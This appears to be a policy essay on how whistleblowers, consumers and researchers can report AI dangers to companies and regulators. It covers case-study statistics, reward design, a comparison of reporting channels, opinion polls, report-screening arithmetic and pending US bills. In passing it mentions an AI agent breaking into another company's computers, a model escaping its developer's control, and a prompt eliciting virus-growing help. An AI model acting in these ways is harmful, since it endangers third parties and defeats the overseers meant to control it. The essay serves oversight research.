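Good data on AI whistleblowers don't exist yet, so Ethan Beri of Oxford and Mauricio Baker of RAND, a research organisation, studied older cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (March 2026). They drew a random sample from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The researchers spent one and a half to three hours on most cases, using interviews and news reports.

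At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported. The only two definite outsiders were Markopolos and Erin Brockovich. In SEC data that the study cites, 62 percent of whistleblowers were insiders, so outsiders may be generally more useful than the famous cases suggest.

Between 57 and 67 percent of the thirty whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The study gives a range because the sources for some cases didn't make clear what happened. Employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 percent, and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half, though it helped the careers of at least 17 percent.

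Only four people, or 13 percent, sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified. This is weak evidence that AI workers don't want anonymity, because people who stay anonymous seldom become well known enough to appear on lists of notable whistleblowers. Beri and Baker recommend allowing anonymous reports despite their own figure, and the SEC and the EU AI Office already accept them.

The sample also left out people who failed to change anything and people who never reported what they knew, so it can't show whether legal protection makes success more likely. The retaliation figure may be too high, because journalists are more interested in a whistleblower who loses a job than in one whose manager fixes the problem. It could also be too low if retaliation silenced some people before anyone heard of them. With only 30 cases, even an unbiased sample would leave the true figure quite uncertain.

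The findings about what discouraged people from reporting are still useful. At least 40 percent of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their report, about as many as had feared retaliation. A law against retaliation doesn't address that doubt, but an agency could reduce it by replying promptly and publishing the outcomes of the reports it receives, as Ganz and Koch also recommend.

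### Rewards when there is no fine

Beri and Baker want an AI whistleblower programme to pay a share of any penalty, as the SEC's programme does. At least 87 percent of the people in their sample seemed to have moral motives, while only 27 percent had financial ones. But only four had used a process that could have paid them, so the sample provides little evidence of how well rewards work. The argument for rewards rests more on experiments and economic theory. In one model that Beri and Baker cite, the best reward rises with the profit a company can make from breaking the law and with how much the whistleblower stands to lose. Both are probably high in AI.

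Ganz and Koch give figures for the pay that employees risk by speaking out. Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Foreign workers who lose their jobs may also lose their visas and then have to pursue a claim from abroad.

A share of a small penalty would not make up for the income a whistleblower could lose. SB 53 doesn't pay rewards, but 10 to 30 percent of its $1 million maximum penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000. The median Anthropic engineer earns more than $300,000 in about seven months. The EU doesn't pay rewards either, but the same percentages of a €15 million fine would be €1.5 million to €4.5 million.

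A bigger problem for this approach is that some dangers are legal. If a company has broken no law, there is no fine to share, however valuable the warning. A bill before the New York City Council has the same gap, because it would give whistleblowers part of any fine or penalty recovered from an AI company. The federal bill offers no rewards. An agency could instead pay a fixed amount from a public fund for a warning that led to an important safety change. The agency would then have to decide which changes were important, which is much harder than taking a percentage of a fine.

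The study also argues that any false reports encouraged by rewards do little damage as long as the agency rejects them. If it did not, companies would expect fines even if they obeyed the law. Rejecting false reports requires enough skilled staff, and the SEC's experience with two people who sent thousands of tips suggests that it can take considerable resources.

### Reporting inside the company

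Most AI workers with a concern will probably tell a manager first, as Kim and Coxon both say they did. SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers and violations internally. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation, and must normally tell its officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter.

The advantage of internal reporting, if a company is willing to listen, is that the people who receive the report already understand the model, can look at all the evidence and can delay a release the same day. They don't need to decide whether the danger is illegal, and nobody has to disclose a secret.

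Of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, half first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually took their concerns outside. This suggests that internal channels often failed them, but it is weak evidence of how often such channels work, because a case would not have become famous if a manager had fixed the problem after the first report.

Ganz and Koch think the board should run the internal channel, independently of executives and the company's lawyers, and that employees should be able to write to the board directly. Such a channel would have been useful in a case like Kim's, where the supervisor who received the complaints had allegedly caused them. Ganz and Koch would also protect what lawyers call duty speech, meaning concerns that employees raise as a normal part of their work. Without a clear rule, a company might argue that a safety tester who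 reported a dangerous result was only doing the job and was not a whistleblower.

AIWI's "Publish Your Policies" campaign asks AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Outsiders could then check whether a policy promises anonymity or allows reports to regulators, although publication wouldn't show whether managers follow it.

Anthropic's employees can also consult the METR staff working at the company, but METR can't order Anthropic to change anything or protect an employee who loses their job.

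### Independent advice

Workers often have to make a legal decision about a technical problem. An engineer may not know whether a skipped test matters, whether it breaches the company's safety framework, or whether describing it to a lawyer would reveal a trade secret. Reporting too early could needlessly end the engineer's career, but waiting could allow a dangerous model to be released.

AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets people in this position put questions anonymously to independent experts through a secure platform. They help choose the experts and are meant to ask without revealing confidential information. AIWI also puts workers in touch with lawyers, some of whom work for free, and offers grants for whistleblowers' defence. The grants are especially useful in cases that will never lead to a fine, because a lawyer who works for a share of an award would earn nothing.

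But an expert who can't see the confidential details can only give general advice. AIWI also lacks the standing that NASA's confidential reporting system has in aviation. An AI worker who wants an official to see the details still has to approach an enforcement agency or an elected body.

### What companies may reasonably keep secret

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. An engineer who finds that a model can design a pathogen should be able to tell the government, but shouldn't post the test results publicly.

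This is a strong argument for confidential reporting to an agency that can store sensitive information securely, but a much weaker one for agreements like OpenAI's in 2024, which would have prevented people from criticising the company even if they revealed no secrets. SB 53 takes roughly this approach. It stops companies from using contracts to block protected reports to officials but does not protect disclosures to the public.

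Ganz and Koch note that international guidelines protect public disclosure when there is an urgent danger or when authorities have persistently failed to act. They don't recommend such protection for the United States because no American law has provided it before. Their caution is understandable while they are trying to get a bill through Congress. But it leaves workers without protection for going to the press, even if an agency has ignored their reports for years, as the SEC ignored Markopolos.

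## What the channels share, where they differ, and what public distrust can supply

An AI worker who goes to the press about a danger that breaks no law has almost no protection, while a pilot who tells NASA about a mistake may escape a suspension. The table compares the rules of all the channels. Car owners' complaints, pilots' reports, nuclear petitions and super-complaints have separate rows because they go to different bodies.

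| Channel | Who may report | What counts | Duty to act | Anonymity | What becomes public | Power behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC tips | Anyone | Possible breach of securities law | None to investigate; owes an award if a tip qualifies | Yes, through a lawyer | Totals and awards | Subpoenas, fines |
| CFPB complaints | Customers of financial companies | A problem with a product or service | Forwards the complaint; the company has 15 to 60 days to reply | No | Database, without new narratives since August 2026 | Examinations, lawsuits |
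| FDA adverse event reports | Anyone; manufacturers must | Harm after using a product, whatever the cause | Must screen drug reports regularly | Names withheld from the public | Individual reports | Warnings, ordered studies, withdrawal of approval |
| NHTSA complaints | Anyone | Possible safety defect | None | Names withheld from the public | Complaints; investigation files, often redacted | Demands for data, recalls |
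| NASA aviation reports | Pilots and other aviation staff | Hazards and mistakes, except accidents and crimes | Sends alerts about continuing hazards | NASA returns the name strip | Reports without names | None |
| NRC petitions | Anyone | A request for action, with specific facts | Reasoned decision, if the NRC accepts the petition | No | Notice and decision | Orders, licence suspension |
| British super-complaints | Designated or eligible organisations | Practices that harm many people | Published reply, usually within 90 to 120 days | No | Response and reasons | Investigations, fines |
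| EU AI Office | The public, downstream providers and insiders, by separate routes | Breaches of the AI Act; the public route excludes model providers' duties | None to investigate; insiders get feedback within 3 to 6 months | Insiders only | Decisions in cases about AI systems | Access to models, fines |
| California incident portal | Anyone; developers must | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Must review developers' reports, may review the public's | Confidential | Combined annual figures from 2027 | Referral; the attorney general can sue |
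| FTC and state attorneys general | Anyone | Unfair or deceptive practices | None | Name optional at the FTC | Totals | Subpoenas, lawsuits |
| US law for AI insiders | Employees | Breaches of law; under SB 53, also catastrophic dangers | Large developers must update covered employees monthly | For internal reports at large developers | Nothing | Lawsuits by workers or the state |

Almost none of these bodies has to investigate what it receives. Several have to reply, but each channel limits the cost of doing so. British regulators take super-complaints from only a few organisations, the NRC gives full reasons only on petitions it accepts, and the CFPB leaves the answer to the company. No channel both lets anyone report anything and promises everyone a reasoned reply, a combination that would be very expensive.

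The AI channels differ most from the older ones in what the public may report. Anyone can report a suspected defect to NHTSA or a suspected fraud to the SEC, and these are the main problems those agencies exist to address. The AI Office's public form excludes frontier developers' safety tests, California's portal covers little except disasters, and the FTC requires a wronged consumer. An outsider who notices that a promised test is missing can write to California's attorney general, but has no right to an answer.

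### What the polls measure

In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, according to the Egyptian news site elbalad.news. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The question about standards seems to have mentioned a downside, since elbalad.news describes people supporting the standards even if they slowed development. That makes the 86 percent more impressive, because people will support almost any safety measure that seems to have no downside.

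In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 percent wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but 61 percent of the Republicans it asked also wanted more regulation.

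Another poll, for ABC News and the Washington Post, found that 57 percent of respondents thought AI was bad for society and 42 percent thought it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Asked whether AI was good or bad for them personally, 50 percent said good and 49 percent said bad. The poll used Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, a standing panel whose members Ipsos recruits by randomly selecting home addresses.

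The gap between those two answers suggests that some of the distrust comes from what people have read or heard, rather than from anything an AI company did to them. A complaint form can only collect what people have noticed. If the Quinnipiac figure is right, roughly 200 million American adults distrust AI executives, yet FedScoop obtained about 200 complaints about major AI companies from the FTC, or one for every million of those adults. Many others may have complained elsewhere, but even a hundred times as many complaints would come from a tiny minority.

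The wording of trust questions also limits what a regulator can learn from the answers. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026), for example, measures an overall impression. Someone who answers "not at all" might be thinking of a chatbot's bad advice, the end of the world or a data center near their home.

Opinion was more evenly divided a few years ago, at least in California. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48 percent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent were optimistic or excited. The surveys' questions and populations differ too much to measure how far opinion has moved since.

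### Which worries a reviewer can use

The ABC poll asked which consequences of AI's growth people considered a "high risk". Hacking of secure computer systems came first at 73 percent, followed by the loss of many jobs (65 percent), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62 percent), greater economic inequality (54 percent) and human extinction (33 percent). The Quinnipiac poll's results were similar. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

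Most of these worries combine something checkable with a choice that no investigator can make. The next table separates the two for five common worries.

| Worry | An act that somebody could check | A choice for elected officials | Who could check the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | An employer's AI tool rejects applicants because of their age | Whether to slow automation or compensate workers | An employment discrimination agency |
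| Privacy | A chatbot still uses details that the user has deleted | What companies may collect for training | The FTC or a state attorney general; in Europe, a data protection authority |
| Children | A teenager's account shows material the company says it blocks | A minimum age for companion chatbots | A state attorney general; Ofcom, if British law covers the service |
| Misuse | A developer skips a promised test of whether its model helps people make weapons | Which abilities are too dangerous to release | California's attorney general; the AI Office, if an insider reports it |
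| Loss of control | An AI agent breaks into another company's computers | Whether to pause the training of more capable models | California's attorney general; the AI Office |

Hacking, the public's biggest worry, is also among the easiest harms to turn into a claim, because the owner of a computer system can often tell that somebody broke in and keep the records. Job losses are among the hardest, because an employer can replace a whole department with software without breaking a rule. The workers may suffer badly, but a complaint would achieve little. Voting is a better way to address job losses. An NBC exit poll in November found that more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau and colleagues.

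A fear of extinction doesn't point to any act that could be checked. It can still lead to useful questions if somebody asks what would have to go wrong first. For example, someone who fears that a model might escape its developer's control could look up which containment measures the developer promised, then check whether its safety reports describe them. The Midas Project did something similar with OpenAI's framework. But few people have the time or knowledge to do this, and polls don't show that they want to. They mostly want somebody competent to do it for them. The people Navigator surveyed put the most trust in independent experts, outside both the government and the AI industry, to regulate AI.

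### Building distrust into routine checks

Political theorists have defended this attitude. John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, argued in 1998 that a society should institutionalise distrust, building checks on power into its routines, so that people can trust each other in daily life. For example, because a shop owner counts the till every evening no matter who is working, the owner can check it without suspecting or accusing anyone of theft, and can leave the cashier alone the rest of the time.

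Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, applied the idea to AI in an article on human oversight under the EU's AI Act. He worried that the overseers themselves may lack skill or have bad incentives, so he wanted rules that assume overseers will sometimes fail, including duties to give reasons, limited terms of office, collective decisions and court review. On this view, the public should distrust the safety reviewer as well as the developer. The SEC's handling of Madoff supports him, since a rule requiring staff to confirm trades with a third party would have caught the fraud whoever did the examination.

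An annual audit of whether an AI developer has kept its safety commitments could find a missing test without a member of the public having to notice it first. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Complaints would still be useful, mainly for showing the auditor what the audit had missed.

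Sceptics object that a channel can calm the public without changing anything. The American political scientist Murray Edelman argued in the 1960s that regulation often reassures the general public while organised interests keep the practical benefits. Experience with the older channels gives this objection some support. Madoff told nervous investors that the SEC had examined him, and petitioners to the NRC believed that the procedure let them do little more than protest. An AI company could likewise point to a complaints portal as evidence of oversight, even if nobody reads the complaints.

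The objection doesn't show that a weak channel is worse than none. Owners' complaints about GM's ignition switch failed for years, but they left dated evidence that auditors later used to identify what NHTSA had missed. An agency can also make false reassurance harder by publishing what it did with the reports, as the FCA did for insurance. In its analysis of the federal whistleblower bill, AIWI suggests that the law should also protect people who go public after reporting has failed, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Agencies would then risk public exposure if they ignored a serious report.

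### Finding 20 serious reports among thousands

Even a well-meaning agency may fail to find the reports that matter. Suppose 10,000 reports about AI arrive in a year and 20 of them describe something serious. Staff or software screen them all, correctly flagging 90 percent of the serious reports and wrongly flagging only 5 percent of the others. A reviewer then needs three hours for each flagged report. The second column shows the results if publicity raises the total to 50,000 without adding any serious reports.

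| | 10,000 reports | 50,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Serious reports flagged | 18 | 18 |
| Other reports flagged | 499 | 2,499 |
| Flagged reports that are serious | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| Time needed for review | 1,551 hours | 7,551 hours |

The screening is equally accurate in both columns, but the second has many more false flags because the 5 percent applies to a much larger number of reports. One full-time reviewer could read every flagged report in the first column in a year. In the second, the same reviewer would get through about a fifth of them and, taking them in random order, would find only about four of the 20 serious ones.

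The agency could require better evidence, such as a date, the product's name and a saved conversation or computer log. Suppose half of the people with nothing serious to report then gave up, and screeners, with better evidence to read, wrongly flagged only 2 percent of the rest. False flags would fall from 2,499 to about 500. But if four of the 20 people with serious reports also gave up, screeners would flag only 14 of the serious reports instead of 18. The four might include an engineer whose proof is on a company computer, or a parent who can't open a dead child's account. Letting people answer "unknown" and explain why would keep some of them, but would add a few false flags.

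Grouping duplicates works very well against copied letters. If the extra 40,000 reports came from 50 templates and software grouped them correctly, staff would be back to screening about 10,000 separate items, with about 500 false flags. If people used AI to reword their letters and the software missed half of the copies, there would be about 1,500 false flags. Grouping can also hide an honest report, since someone with a real problem may have used a template to describe it. Staff should therefore read whatever differs between the copies, such as dates, product versions and attachments. They should also record how many people wrote, because 300 independent customer reports of the same fault are much better evidence than one.

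Identity checks address a different problem, which is one person filing thousands of reports. At the SEC, a limit on reports per person would have removed more than half of the whistleblower tips in fiscal 2024. It would not have stopped 40,000 people from each sending one copied letter. Identity checks mainly burden insiders, who may reasonably fear that their name will leak, and people without their own phone or e-mail address. The AI Office's secure inbox is a good compromise because it lets staff question a whistleblower repeatedly without knowing who they are. An agency could limit the number of reports from each inbox, though a determined person could open several.

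None of these measures shows whether a report is true. To find out, the agency needs a second check that uses different evidence, such as the developer's own logs from the time of the alleged incident. If the second check were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would reduce the 18 serious reports and 2,499 others to about 16 and 125. One in nine of the remaining reports would then be serious, enough to justify investigating each one properly. Having two people read the same persuasive letter would not provide an independent check, because both might wrongly believe it. Somebody therefore needs the power to demand the logs.

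### A national AI hotline

In *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI*, the law scholar Frazier (2026) proposes a single online portal where consumers would report their experiences with AI products. Ideally, all 50 states would run it together, perhaps through the National Association of Attorneys General. He wants it to ask for good and neutral experiences as well as complaints, so that officials don't base policy on the most dramatic stories in the news. Legislators could use the results to decide whether they need new laws, and companies could use them to improve their products.

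A single portal would help people who don't know where to complain. Ana, the chatbot user in Portugal, had to know who had built the model before she could choose an authority, and Americans have to work out which of 50 attorneys general and several federal agencies to contact. Standard questions on the portal would also make it easier to notice when people in different states report the same fault.

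Asking for positive reports is a less convincing idea. Frazier accepts that hotline users may not be typical and hopes that praise will balance the complaints. But people who volunteer praise aren't typical either, and companies could encourage satisfied customers to write in. A survey of randomly chosen users would give a much better picture of ordinary experience.

Frazier also says that the hotline must protect personal information and check submissions for fakes, but argues that now is not the time to dwell on such details. Yet the sorting problem lies in those details. If one American adult in 1,000 used the hotline each year, it would receive about 270,000 reports. With the screening described above, about 13,500 would need a closer look, which would occupy 26 full-time reviewers before anyone started an investigation.

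He lists greater consumer confidence, and so greater demand for AI, among the hotline's benefits. That confidence would be welcome if the hotline made products safer, but otherwise it would be the false reassurance that sceptics expect. The hotline would also do little for the safety of frontier models before release, since consumers don't see them until then. It is better suited to complaints about scams, false advertising and harmful chatbots.

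### Incident databases and flaw reports

Independent databases already collect public reports of AI failures. The best known is the AI Incident Database, whose editors group news articles and other submissions about one event under a single incident number. They do this for free, and a regulator could use the database to check whether a problem had happened before. But an event that no journalist covered is much less likely to appear, and the editors can't demand a developer's logs. The number of incidents may also rise only because reporters have become more interested in AI.

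A database with official backing could fill some of these gaps. Bommasani and colleagues recommend adverse event reporting for AI because even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm after release. They propose thresholds for who must report, based for example on how many people a product reaches, that would be revised as the technology changes. Mandatory reporting would capture events that never reached the news. But as with Essure, the reports alone couldn't show which harms the product had caused.

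Flaw reports from outsiders are easier to verify. Security researchers have long told companies about weaknesses in their software, explained how to reproduce each flaw, and given the companies time to fix it before publishing. In March 2025, Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed a similar system for general-purpose AI, with standard report forms, legal protection for good-faith researchers and a way to send one report to every developer whose model might have the same flaw.

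Suppose a researcher finds that a certain prompt makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Her report gives the prompt, the model's version and the number of attempts that worked, seven out of ten. A reviewer with access to the same version can repeat the test in an afternoon. An agency could reject the false claims in 500 such reports far more quickly than those in 500 letters about a company's attitude to safety.

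Researchers need legal protection because a company's terms of use may forbid this kind of probing, and the company can close their accounts. Bommasani and colleagues also support such safe harbours. But outsiders can test only the models they can reach, so flaw reporting would not have revealed what OpenAI's unreleased agents were doing in July. The developer, which normally receives the report first, may also disagree that the flaw is serious. Sending a copy to a regulator would help when that happens.

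### Letting chosen organisations complain about AI safety

A fourth option would extend the British super-complaint to frontier AI. A government would designate perhaps 20 consumer and safety organisations, and a regulator would have to answer their complaints publicly within a fixed time. If each organisation filed two complaints a year, one reviewer could spend nearly a week on each of the 40. The organisations would do most of the screening themselves, since filing a weak complaint would damage their reputations.

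This would suit complaints about safety frameworks particularly well, because groups like the Midas Project can already research them from published documents. If the EU amended the AI Act to allow it, Ben could take his complaint about the missing chemical weapons test to a designated organisation instead of looking for a company whose product could serve as a pretext.

People would argue over which organisations to designate. A government could leave out its critics, and many AI safety groups take money from donors with strong views about the companies. Setting criteria, as for complaints to Ofcom, reduces the risk that critics are left out but makes each complainant prove its eligibility. Some worries would also have no organisation to raise them. The public could still send individual complaints by the ordinary routes, and the regulator could share any patterns it found in those complaints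 with the designated groups.

For frontier safety, this proposal and flaw reporting look more useful than a hotline, because both produce claims that a reviewer can start checking the same day. The hotline would be better for finding unstudied harms that affect many customers.

### What the bills in Congress would give the public

Congress is considering three major bills on frontier AI, and at least one version would create a public reporting route. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a new Commerce Department official to set up a confidential reporting system within 180 days of the law's passage. Developers and members of the public could use it to report critical safety incidents, and their reports would include much the same details as in California.

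The bill also has the main weakness of California's system, because the official must review developers' reports but may ignore the public's. An annual report to Congress would leave out any incidents the official hadn't reviewed.

The bill improves on California's law in two ways. First, its definition of an incident covers any loss of control of a frontier model and any theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. Hugging Face could probably have reported the July break-in under this definition. Second, state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports, so one of them might still read a complaint that the federal official never opened. States could also sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

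The same text would require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks, and to publish a summary of the findings. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, apart from the fee. Braithwaite had this kind of routine check in mind, and it would probably settle disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex more reliably than a public form.

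The reporting system would be risky for insiders, however. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the July bill accepts confidential reports from any member of the public but does not protect whistleblowers, as an earlier draft by the same sponsors did. An engineer who used the form might have to rely on state law for protection if the company found out. Another critic, in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, doubts that the bill does enough to set up the office that would carry it out. Reports would achieve little if that office had nobody to read them.

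Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version would let states keep more protective laws, according to her November 19 summary, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The July version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The change would protect California's portal and any improvements the state makes to it.

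The other two bills rely more on inspectors than on complaints. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise incident reporting by frontier developers, independent checks and civil penalties, but don't mention complaints from the public. Neither do Hashim and colleagues in their comparison of the three bills.

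The SAFE AI Act might still help outsiders through the courts. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If victims could sue under it, a company whose servers an AI agent had attacked would have a stronger remedy than filling in a form, because a court can order the developer to hand over its logs. This wouldn't help somebody worried about an attack that hadn't happened yet. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

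The groups most likely to use a public complaints route have not made it a priority. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Encode and other organisations sent Senate leaders their minimum demands for a federal law in a September 16 letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. They said whistleblower protection also deserved attention, but did not ask for a public complaints route.
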